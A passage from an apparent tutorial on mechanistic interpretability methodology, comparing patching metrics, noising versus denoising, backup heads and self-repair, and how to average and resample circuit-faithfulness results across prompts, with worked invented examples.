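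The floor is a problem for denoising, which starts from the corrupted run. Noising starts from the clean run, where the probability of the indirect object was 0.48 and could move either way. On a task where the model gives the correct answer a probability near 1, noising would have a ceiling problem instead, because removing a negative head could hardly raise the probability.

Dividing by the corrupted probability does not solve the problem. Stolfo and colleagues used a metric of this kind to study arithmetic. When Zhang and Nanda tried it on GPT-J with replaced numbers, it produced an extremely sharp peak, mainly because the right answer's probability in the corrupted run was so small that dividing by it magnified every difference between layers.

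Zhang and Nanda recommend avoiding probability as a metric in general. Their argument is strongest when the corrupted run gives the correct answer a probability close to zero. Readers can check whether this is the case if a paper reports the probability of the correct answer in both the clean and corrupted runs.

### A broken model can look half repaired

Logit difference also has a serious flaw, because it can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit stays the same. In denoising, the corrupted model usually starts out confident in the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately will therefore tend to raise the score.

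Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 3 and the corrupted run has −3. If a patch breaks the computation so that the model has no preference between the two answers, the difference becomes 0. The patching effect is then (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, which looks like a 50% recovery. The table below uses invented numbers to compare this patch with one that restores half of the behaviour. The "other tokens" column gives the logit that a single token would need to match the combined probability of the rest of the vocabulary.

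| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Other tokens | Logit difference | Patching effect | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 12 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 13 | 11 | −3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Restoring patch | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Wrecking patch | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

The remedy is to report the two answers separately. The restoring patch raises "Paris" from 10 to 12.5, while the wrecking patch lowers it to 4. Raw logits need care because adding the same number to all of them does not change the output. Using log probabilities avoids this problem, as does subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Of the metrics Heimersheim and Nanda compare, they list only logit difference as definitely open to the false positive, and the plain logit as possibly open to it. Log probability, probability and accuracy are safe from it.

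A logit difference also depends on which wrong answer the experimenter chose. *Persona* prompts, which tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, can change its answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) deals with this by reporting two metrics: whether the patch makes the correct option's logit the highest of the four, and how much that logit changes relative to the average over all four. The second metric captures components that help by lowering the incorrect options' logits, which the correct option's logit alone would miss.

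### Negative components make partial circuits look complete

Components that work against the right answer can also make faithfulness scores misleading when an experimenter tests a whole circuit. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and its negative heads subtract 3, for a total of 3. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and none of the negative heads also scores 3, so its faithfulness is 100% even though it omits half of what produces the answer and everything that opposes it. Heimersheim and Nanda called this "an unsolved problem" in 2024.

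In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. Their metric was the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. They tested circuits in Qwen3-4B by taking every head outside the circuit and replacing its output at the end of the prompt with its output on another prompt.

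A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the full model's score. When enlarged to 189 heads, the circuit beat the full model by 0.89 on one kind of label, where the full model scored about 0.55, and by 1.26 on another, where it scored about 1.14. Most of the late-layer heads still outside the circuit were, on balance, suppressing the right answer.

Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It may well contain all the heads needed to produce the answer, but its score is more than double the model's, so it does not reproduce the model's behaviour. Testing heads one at a time would have shown little of the opposing heads' combined effect. Removing 24 of them together raised the score by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but removing any one of them alone raised it by no more than 0.13.

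Researchers have responded by separating two goals that the word "faithfulness" had covered. The *MIB* benchmark first scales the circuit's logit difference $m(C)$ so that 0 is a model with everything ablated, $m(\varnothing)$, and 1 is the full model, $m(N)$:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

It then measures $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and computes two areas. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$, so it rewards circuits that perform the task well, including those that outperform the model. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises values of $f$ above 1 as much as values below it. A circuit with $f = 1.4$ therefore improves the CPR but worsens the CMD.

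*Query Circuits* (2025) uses a similar idea for circuits that explain a single prompt. Its metric divides the gap between the circuit and the model by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, caps the result at 1, and subtracts it from 1. If the clean run scores 3 and the corrupted run scores −3, circuits scoring 1.5 and 4.5 both get 0.75.

Penalising distance exposes circuits that overshoot, but not cancellation. The imaginary circuit with half of the helpful contribution matches the model exactly, so it gets a perfect score on *Query Circuits*' measure and adds nothing to CMD at its size. Distance scores can also penalise accurate methods. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) observes that a method that correctly identifies strong negative components will add them to the circuit early. This lowers the circuit's performance at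 small sizes and so worsens its CMD.

Part of the problem arises when experimenters choose what goes into the circuit. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their effects. They note that ranking by signed effect would produce a circuit that performs better, but would leave out edges that matter because they hurt performance. A paper that reports a circuit's score should therefore also state whether components that hurt performance could be included.

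### KL divergence as a response, and its costs

KL divergence penalises any departure from the model's output, in either direction and on any token. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) makes the main case for it. Their algorithm starts from the whole network, corrupts one edge at a time, and removes an edge from the circuit if corrupting it raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold.

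When an early version of the algorithm maximised logit difference instead, the circuit's score varied between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single IOI run, although the published circuit scores 3.55. Trying to match the model's logit difference was also unstable. Once the score had risen above the model's, the algorithm discarded components it would otherwise have kept, so the result depended on the order in which it visited them.

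Conmy and colleagues also measured how well the algorithm recovered published circuits, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than with KL divergence, compared with 0.59 and 0.46 with each task's own metric. On the documentation task, the two metrics nearly tied. A different algorithm, which scores components by gradients, recovered the IOI circuit better with the task's metric (0.84 against 0.79), so the advantage of KL divergence does not hold for every method. Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the "least flawed" of the metrics they tried.

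Their results for the documentation task show the value of printing two metrics side by side:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Found by minimising KL divergence | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Found by maximising logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reconstructed from earlier researchers' description | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

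The 258-edge circuit recovers more than 100% of the behaviour as measured by logit difference, but its KL divergence shows that its output still differs from the model's.

Even so, KL divergence is an unreliable way of finding negative components. Conmy and colleagues never recovered the negative name movers by maximising logit difference. They recovered them by minimising KL divergence, but only at a very low threshold that also included many heads outside the published circuit. Zhang and Nanda's results are also mixed. When they replaced the two names at the start of the IOI sentence, KL divergence missed the two negative heads that logit difference detected. When they replaced the years in the greater-than task, only KL divergence detected a negative head.

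KL divergence covers the model's whole output distribution, so if a patch changes the probability of "the" or a comma, the metric counts that along with the change in the answer. This is useful for testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's whole output, but it can hide a small effect on one specific choice.

Using divergence as the metric also causes a technical problem for *attribution patching*, which saves computation by estimating the effect of each patch from the metric's gradient in the clean run. The clean run's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs (five in their experiments).

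KL divergence can also come out as infinite. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that this sometimes happened, for instance with Pythia-160M. In theory, softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, but a computer rounds a small enough number to zero, and the KL formula then divides by it. This happened in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Wu and colleagues therefore reported only logit and probability differences, though they say their KL experiments led to no qualitatively different conclusions. Computing log probabilities directly from the logits should prevent the infinite values. Researchers who report KL divergence should state how they computed it.

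### Putting the metrics in one table

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many metrics and keeping them in one table, with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each metric. The extra metrics add little computation, because running the model takes far more than scoring its output. They regard agreement among the metrics as stronger evidence than any single metric, and when the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most.

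Disagreement is also informative, since the definitions imply what each pattern is likely to mean:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Logit difference rises, but the right answer's log probability falls | The patch hurt the wrong answer more than the right one, perhaps by breaking the model |
| The right answer's probability rises, but logit difference does not | The patch raised both answers, for example by making any name more likely |
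| Logit difference changes, but probability barely does | The probability is close to 0 or 1 |
| Accuracy jumps, but logit difference changes only slightly | On many prompts, the two answers were nearly tied |
| Logit difference returns to its clean value, but KL divergence stays high | The patch restored the choice between the two answers, but not the rest of the output |

The first pattern is a reason not to trust logit difference automatically when the metrics conflict. In the earlier example of the wrecking patch, logit difference is misleading, while the log probability of the right answer leads to the correct conclusion.

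Agreement among metrics mainly rules out errors that come from the scale of measurement. The metrics all summarise the same patched run, so they are not independent evidence. If the corrupted prompt removed the wrong information, or the noise pushed the model into unnatural states, all the metrics can support the same misleading conclusion.

Authors who lack room for the whole table can report the log probabilities of the right and wrong answers in the clean, corrupted and patched runs of each prompt. Readers can then calculate the logit difference, the probability and the scaled patching effect, and check for both the probability floor and the broken-model false positive. Rank and KL divergence depend on the other tokens, so authors have to report those separately.

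## In which direction should activations be patched?

Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run. Noising goes the other way. In the Eiffel Tower example it takes these steps:

1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and save the activation of the component under study.
2. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the output.
3. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" again, overwrite the component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".

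Denoising and noising measure different things, so one score is not simply the other with its sign reversed. Denoising restores one activation in a run where everything relevant is corrupted, so the score depends on how much of the original behavior that activation can recover on its own. Noising corrupts one activation in a clean run, so the score depends on how much of that behavior the rest of the model can still produce.

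### AND gates, OR gates and sums

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit in which components A and B feed component C, and only C affects the output. Each component has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

If C = A AND B, noising A makes C compute 0 AND 1, which is 0, and the behaviour breaks. Denoising A makes C compute 1 AND 0, which is also 0, so the behaviour isn't restored. If C = A OR B, noising A gives 0 OR 1, which is 1, and nothing changes. Denoising A gives 1 OR 0, which is also 1, and the behaviour is completely restored. The same holds for B. In both circuits, noising C itself breaks the behaviour and denoising C restores it.

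*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third case, the ADDER gate, in which C = A + B. Patching an input to this gate in either direction shifts the output by that input's share.

| How C combines A and B | Noising one component at a time finds | Denoising one component at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | A, B and C | C |
| OR | C | A, B and C |
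| Sum | A, B and C | A, B and C |

(Anyone who checks this against Heimersheim and Nanda's guide should know that its paragraph on the OR gate twice prints "denoising" where the logic requires "noising".)

### Why late components look sufficient

Heimersheim and Nanda's second toy circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Attention head L0H0, in the first layer, copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Neuron L1N42, in the next layer, responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words.

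| Patched activation | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | Breaks the completion | No effect |
| Embedding of "Peace" | Breaks the completion | No effect |
| Output of head L0H0 | Breaks the completion | No effect |
| Output of neuron L1N42 | Breaks the completion | Restores the completion |

Heimersheim and Nanda count the embeddings as one part, so noising finds three parts and denoising finds one. The neuron acts as an AND gate that needs both the head's output and the embedding of "Peace", so restoring only one of them does not help.

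Denoising the neuron works even though both words and the head stay corrupted. The neuron's saved activation was computed from clean inputs, so patching it in brings along the result of all the earlier computation. In the extreme case, denoising the residual stream at the final position after the last layer restores the output perfectly in any model on any task but reveals nothing about the mechanism, because the model computes its logits directly from that vector.

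Path patching shows the same asymmetry. Restoring two paths together, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore the completion. To keep the completion while noising everything else, the experimenter has to leave three paths clean, those two and the one from the head to the neuron.

### What each result supports

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it. A sufficient set need not contain the whole circuit. For example, a circuit might have one chain from A to B to C and another from D to E to F, with the output needing both C and F. Restoring only B and E, two of the six components, is enough because the model then recomputes C and F from them. Any pair with one component from each chain would also work, so there are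 nine sufficient pairs. Each pair is a *cross-section* of the circuit, a set of components that cuts every route from the input to the output.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Noising breaks the behaviour | The clean run cannot do without this activation when this corrupted value takes its place | Whether the activation is enough on its own |
| Noising changes nothing | The rest of the model can maintain the behaviour | Whether the component is irrelevant, redundant or simply the same on both prompts |
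| Denoising restores the behaviour | The activation carries enough information, given everything the two prompts share | Whether the clean run needs it, and which earlier components produced it |
| Denoising changes nothing | The activation is not enough on its own | Whether the component is irrelevant, needs a partner or is the same on both prompts |

A positive result in either direction holds only for the corrupted prompt used, because patching cannot detect a component that behaves the same on the clean and corrupted prompts.

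*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still gives these definitions, and Nadaf's library labels its noising and denoising modes to match. But researchers also use "sufficiency" for a different experiment. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, describes a "causal sufficiency" test that ablates every component outside the proposed circuit by setting it to zero. Researchers who call a circuit "sufficient" therefore need to say which experiment they ran.

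### Four tests of a whole circuit

An experimenter with a proposed circuit can patch either the circuit or everything outside it (its complement). Each can be patched in two directions, which gives the four tests that Miller and colleagues set out. The last two columns of the table below show each test applied to a deliberately incomplete proposal that includes A and leaves out B, while C responds freely. This proposal should fail a useful test.

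| Prompt | Activations patched in | Where | Expected if the circuit is right | AND gate, B missing | OR gate, B missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted | Circuit | Behaviour breaks | Passes | Fails |
| Corrupted | Clean | Circuit | Behaviour returns | Fails | Passes |
| Clean | Corrupted | Complement | Behaviour survives | Fails | Passes |
| Corrupted | Clean | Complement | Behaviour stays absent | Passes | Fails |

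No single test detects both omissions. Restoring the circuit and corrupting the complement detect a missing AND input but not a missing OR input. The other two tests do the reverse. Wang and colleagues obtained their 87% score for the IOI circuit by corrupting the complement, which could not have revealed a redundant component they had left out. This is one reason they needed a separate completeness test.

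The table also shows that denoising A gives the same result as noising everything except A, because both leave A clean and B corrupted. A sweep instead compares denoising A with noising A, which leave the model in opposite states.

In a transformer, even patching experiments that are true mirror images can give different results. Miller and colleagues point out that when an experimenter restores a circuit's activations in a corrupted run, clean information can leak along connections outside the circuit. For example, a head outside the circuit may read a restored activation and pass it on. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit blocks those routes, so it is the stricter test of whether the circuit can do the task alone.

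### Backup heads and self-repair

Trained models contain redundancy, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of such backups as OR gates. They still expect noising to detect the main component, because the backups compensate only partly for its loss. They cite 70% compensation, so noising a head that adds $X$ to the logit would still have an effect of $0.3X$.

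That figure comes from a different experiment. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) replaced the output of whole attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. For the middle layers, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from later attention layers that contributed more. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit, and lowered it less once it had fallen. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs, so the 70% does not measure how well a backup head replaces a damaged one.

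Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much models compensate when the output of a single attention head is replaced on ordinary text. They compared the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds directly to the correct token's logit, with the drop in that logit after the replacement. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. Repair was common in the later layers of several model families, but it varied so much between heads and tokens that they rejected any fixed repair rate, such as 70%. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's direct effect.

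Some of the repair came from the final normalisation rather than from other components taking over. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone offset around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They think partial repair rarely ruins a search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest, but components near the threshold can be wrongly included or excluded.

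More recent IOI measurements show how much single-component noising can miss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, and the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. When they also removed the eight backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

Denoising would have found the backups in a true OR gate, because both inputs are active in the clean run and either can restore the output. But a dormant backup does almost nothing in the clean run, so its clean activation contains little worth copying, and neither direction will detect it. Gong and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model.

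Their remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once with the name movers in place and once with them removed, and to rank candidates by how much their effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at recovering the eight known backups, against 0.60 for ordinary single ablation. But the experimenter has to know the main heads first, since removing other trios of heads that did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40.

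Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. They moved a component's activation in steps from its clean value to its value on a counterfactual prompt, and measured how later units responded. If a backup switches on, its response should stay flat until the signal has dropped far enough and then rise. But 68 of 81 units in four models of seven to nine billion parameters responded linearly, as did seven of the ten IOI heads they could test in GPT-2 small. All seven heads were *counterweights*, which oppose the signal in proportion to its strength even without an intervention.

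Completely removing a head cannot show whether another head switches on as a backup or responds gradually. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference, and a second head adds 2 minus two thirds of whatever the name mover adds. The second head adds 0 in the clean run, so it looks dormant, and adds 2 when the name mover is removed, as a backup that had switched on would. Only removing the name mover in steps reveals that the relationship is linear. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similarly gradual pattern in Pythia-410M, where the backup response grew and the suppression of the answer faded as ten retrieval heads were removed one at a time.

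If Ahmad and colleagues are right, running both directions will not solve the problem in these cases. In the invented example, noising the name mover lowers the total from 3 to 2, and denoising it raises the total from 2 to 3. Both directions give an effect of 1, although the head's own output contributes 3.

### Disagreement in real models

The best evidence that noising and denoising find different circuits in practice comes from Chen and colleagues. They ran three circuit-finding algorithms on GPT-2 small in both directions, on IOI, greater-than and pronoun-noun agreement. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. With Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, the three groups were nearly equal in size. This implies that noising and denoising circuits of the same size shared only about half their edges, a Jaccard index of roughly one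 third.

The labels matched what earlier researchers knew about IOI. OR edges mostly connected heads of the same type to the same downstream head, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND edges tended to connect heads of different types, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head that both feed an induction head. But the labels depend on the experimenter's cutoff. If one circuit is allowed many more edges than the other, additive edges are mislabeled as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits about equal in size. This reduced the mislabeling in their checks, but equal size remains an assumption.

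Combining noising and denoising produced more complete circuits. At the same number of edges, removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing the circuit found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. Faithfulness hardly changed for two of the three algorithms, as expected, since a circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to reproduce the behaviour. It clearly improved only for the algorithm that estimates effects from gradients, which misses OR inputs altogether when noising. Circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful.

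Vaidyanathan and colleagues' noising and denoising rankings also agreed only weakly when the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. In the model that switches to French, Kulumba and colleagues recovered about 22% of the trigger's effect by restoring the attention output of layer 17, but zeroing that output did not reduce the effect enough to confirm that it plays a role.

### When one direction is enough

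Patching in both directions doubles the number of patched runs, which takes very little extra compute for GPT-2 small. Nadaf noised all 64 attention and MLP sublayers of an eight-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores answers) in about 30 minutes on one GPU, so denoising would presumably have added another half hour.

Nadaf ran only noising, which makes one finding hard to interpret. The last MLP layers made the largest direct contributions to the score, yet noising them had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes this to parallel paths that compensate. Denoising could have tested this, because active parallel paths should each restore part of the score. The explanation looks doubtful for the very last MLP anyway, since only the normalisation and the scoring step come after it. That MLP may have added about the same amount for both answers.

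Patching in both directions is redundant in one common design, where the dataset contains every prompt pair twice, with the clean and corrupted labels swapped. For example, one pair might have "John and Mary … John" as the clean prompt and "John and Mary … Mary" as the corrupted prompt. Denoising a head in this pair is the same computation as noising it in the swapped pair, because both run the same prompt and insert the same activation. The scaled logit-difference effects of the two directions are therefore identical when averaged over the dataset. The directions can differ when the corrupted prompt removes the task altogether, for example by using three unrelated names.

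The choice of direction depends on the claim. Noising is enough to show that the model relies on a component, and denoising is enough to show that an activation carries the information that decides the answer. To show that a circuit can perform the task, an experimenter can noise everything outside it. Showing that a component plays *no* part requires at least patching in both directions, plus a run with the main components removed if the model may contain dormant backups.

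## How should results over many prompts be reported?

Researchers usually run a patching experiment on hundreds of prompts and report one average. That number depends on how they compute the average, and even a sensible average may differ greatly from the results on most individual prompts.

### One circuit, three averages

Suppose an experimenter tests a circuit on four prompts, with the rest of the model ablated. The numbers are invented.

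| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 400% |

The *ratio of means* divides the circuit's average by the model's average, which gives 2.5 / 3.125 = 80%. The *mean of ratios* averages the last column and gives 150%. The median of that column is 75%. With correct arithmetic, a paper could therefore report either that the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour or that it exceeds the model by 50%.

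The two means differ in how they weight the prompts. If $M_i$ is the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $F_i$ is the circuit's, then

$$\frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i M_i} = \sum_i w_i \frac{F_i}{M_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{M_i}{\sum_j M_j}$$

The ratio of means is also an average of the per-prompt ratios, but it weights each prompt by how strongly the full model favors the right answer. Prompt 4 gets a weight of 4% instead of 25%.

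The mean of ratios and the ratio of means are both unreliable when the dataset includes prompts that the full model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) counts 640 such prompts among 60,000 IOI prompts, or about 1%. On these prompts $M_i$ is negative, so a circuit scores below zero if it gives the right answer and above zero if it repeats the model's mistake. Suppose the invented dataset had a fifth prompt, on which the model scores −0.5 and the circuit scores 2. The mean of ratios would fall from 150% to 40% and the median from 75% to 50%, while the ratio of means would rise from 80% to exactly 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on only one prompt in five.

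Authors therefore need to state which formula they used and whether they dropped the prompts that the model gets wrong.

### The spread behind the 87%

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score of 87% for the IOI circuit is a ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, the score was substantially higher. The middle half of the individual prompts' scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts. For the circuit that completes Python documentation, the probability assigned to the correct answer also varied widely from prompt to prompt.

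Miller and colleagues are also concerned about how researchers choose circuits. If an experimenter keeps or drops components according to the average score, components that overshoot on some prompts can offset shortfalls on others, bringing the average close to 100% even if the circuit matches the model on hardly any prompt. They argue that an ideal circuit should have low variance as well as a good average, and they encourage researchers to evaluate both the average and the worst case.

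The worst score on any prompt isn't very informative when the score is a ratio, because a single prompt with a tiny denominator can determine it. Quartiles are more useful because they don't depend on how extreme the outliers are. The share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers is also more useful, because computing it doesn't require dividing by a logit difference.

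The number of prompts can also affect the score itself. Wang and colleagues calculated the averages for their mean ablation from only about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily as they enlarged this reference set. A paper that uses mean ablation should therefore report both the number of prompts used to calculate the averages and the number used to test the circuit.

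### Where the extreme scores come from

Wu and colleagues argue that the variation between prompts is "largely benign". They measured *unfaithfulness*, the distance of the score from 1, after subtracting the corrupted run's result from both the circuit's and the model's. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose between singular and plural verbs. On one such prompt, GPT-2 small's circuit had an unfaithfulness of 20, while most prompts built from the same template scored well. They had extracted a separate circuit for every prompt, so the high value could not have come from using a circuit averaged over many prompts that fitted this one badly. Adding edges did not reliably help. With 31 edges, the unfaithfulness on this prompt was 0.267, but in some larger circuits it rose to around 80.

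The extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model behaved almost the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so the denominator was close to zero. When Wu and colleagues measured the gap between circuit and model without dividing, these prompts tended to have smaller gaps than the others. In the invented table, prompt 4 also has the most extreme percentage but a gap of only 1.5, compared with 2 on prompts 2 and 3.

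Wu and colleagues also explain why a circuit of a given size captures a smaller share of the behaviour on prompts where the behaviour is weak. When the behaviour is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more, while the minor edges contribute only slightly more. The minor edges that the circuit leaves out therefore make up a larger part of the total when the behaviour is weak. They call this *selective contribution scaling*, and they found the trend in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on all three tasks they tried.

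They recommend the ratio of means for two reasons. Automated methods choose edges by their average effect over all prompts, so a score built from the same averages measures what the method selected for. The ratio of means also gives little weight to prompts with small denominators.

This is a good reason to report the ratio of means as the headline figure, but it explains the outliers better than the rest of the spread. A few near-zero denominators hardly move the quartiles, so if the middle half of the scores spans 50 points, either the model shows the behaviour only weakly on many prompts or the circuit really differs from the model on many of them. Wu and colleagues tested circuits found by a gradient-based method, not Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit, so their results don't show which explanation applies to the 87% figure.

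The ratio of means also lets errors in opposite directions cancel, which is how the fifth invented prompt brought it to 100%. Averaging the absolute gap in logits avoids both the cancellation and the small denominators. In the example, this average is about 1.4 for the first four prompts and rises to 1.6 with the fifth. A scatter plot of the circuit's logit difference against the model's, with one point per prompt, shows all of this. Points on the diagonal are prompts on which the two agree.

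### Name orders and templates

Some of the variation between prompts is systematic. IOI datasets contain two name orders, labeled with A for the indirect object and B for the subject. The running example, which starts "When John and Mary", is BABA. If it started "When Mary and John", it would be ABBA. The same algorithm solves both, but Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored systematically higher on BABA prompts. The 87% pools both orders, so a dataset with more BABA prompts would give the same circuit a better score.

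Pooling can also mislead in a sweep over single components. If a head raised the logit difference by 0.4 in one order and lowered it by 0.4 in the other, its average effect would be zero, the same as that of a head that did nothing.

The wording of the prompt may matter even more than the order of the names. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 prompts for one task, written in many templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Single-prompt circuits are noisy, but noise alone would not group them by template. They found template-dependent circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on all three tasks. In two code models, circuits from different templates of a task about closing quotation marks had an average Jaccard index of about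 0.37.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a method that traces information through the model without patching. Its IOI dataset is balanced between ABBA and BABA prompts and across 15 wordings. The circuits for individual prompts clustered into families according to template, and the signals inside a name mover head could differ between families that shared it.

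A circuit extracted from one template can fail on another, as in an example from Wu and colleagues. They extracted one circuit from the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another from "The teachers the parent". The model should favour plural verbs after the first prompt and verbs that agree with "parent" after the second. The metric for both was the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model scored 0.12 and the prompt's own circuit scored 0.07, but the circuit from the first prompt scored −0.22, which means it favoured the wrong verbs.

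 The exact figure matters less than the sign, which no average over templates would have revealed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. A weaker conclusion is safer, since a circuit found with a mixed dataset might still work on most wordings. Researchers can test whether it does by extracting the circuit from some templates, scoring it on others, and reporting a separate result for each template and name order.

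### Stability under resampling

Variation between prompts also affects which components end up in the circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI and greater-than prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

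Averages are still useful when effects vary across prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But small errors matter when an algorithm selects a circuit by applying a cutoff to the averages. An edge whose true effect is 2% above the cutoff will often fall below it in another sample of prompts, and a large model can have many such edges.

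Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences with *bootstrap resampling*, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular sample:

1. From a dataset of $N$ prompts, draw $N$ at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts appear more than once, and about 37% of the originals don't appear at all.
2. Run the whole circuit search on the new dataset.
3. Repeat until there are 100 datasets and 100 circuits.
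4. Calculate the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits and take the average.

They used EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues' version of EAP, which averages the gradient over blended inputs. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for each condition and, in the last column, the share of prompts on which the bootstrap circuits' answers differed from the model's.

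| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases | Disagreement with the model (bootstrap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% |
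| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested | 8% |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested | 80% |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested | 75% |

The bootstrap results have an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, which corresponds to sharing about 89% of edges. Only one of the eight combinations meets this threshold. Méloux and colleagues describe the threshold as tentative and ask authors whose circuits fall short to report the result with a caveat rather than withhold it.

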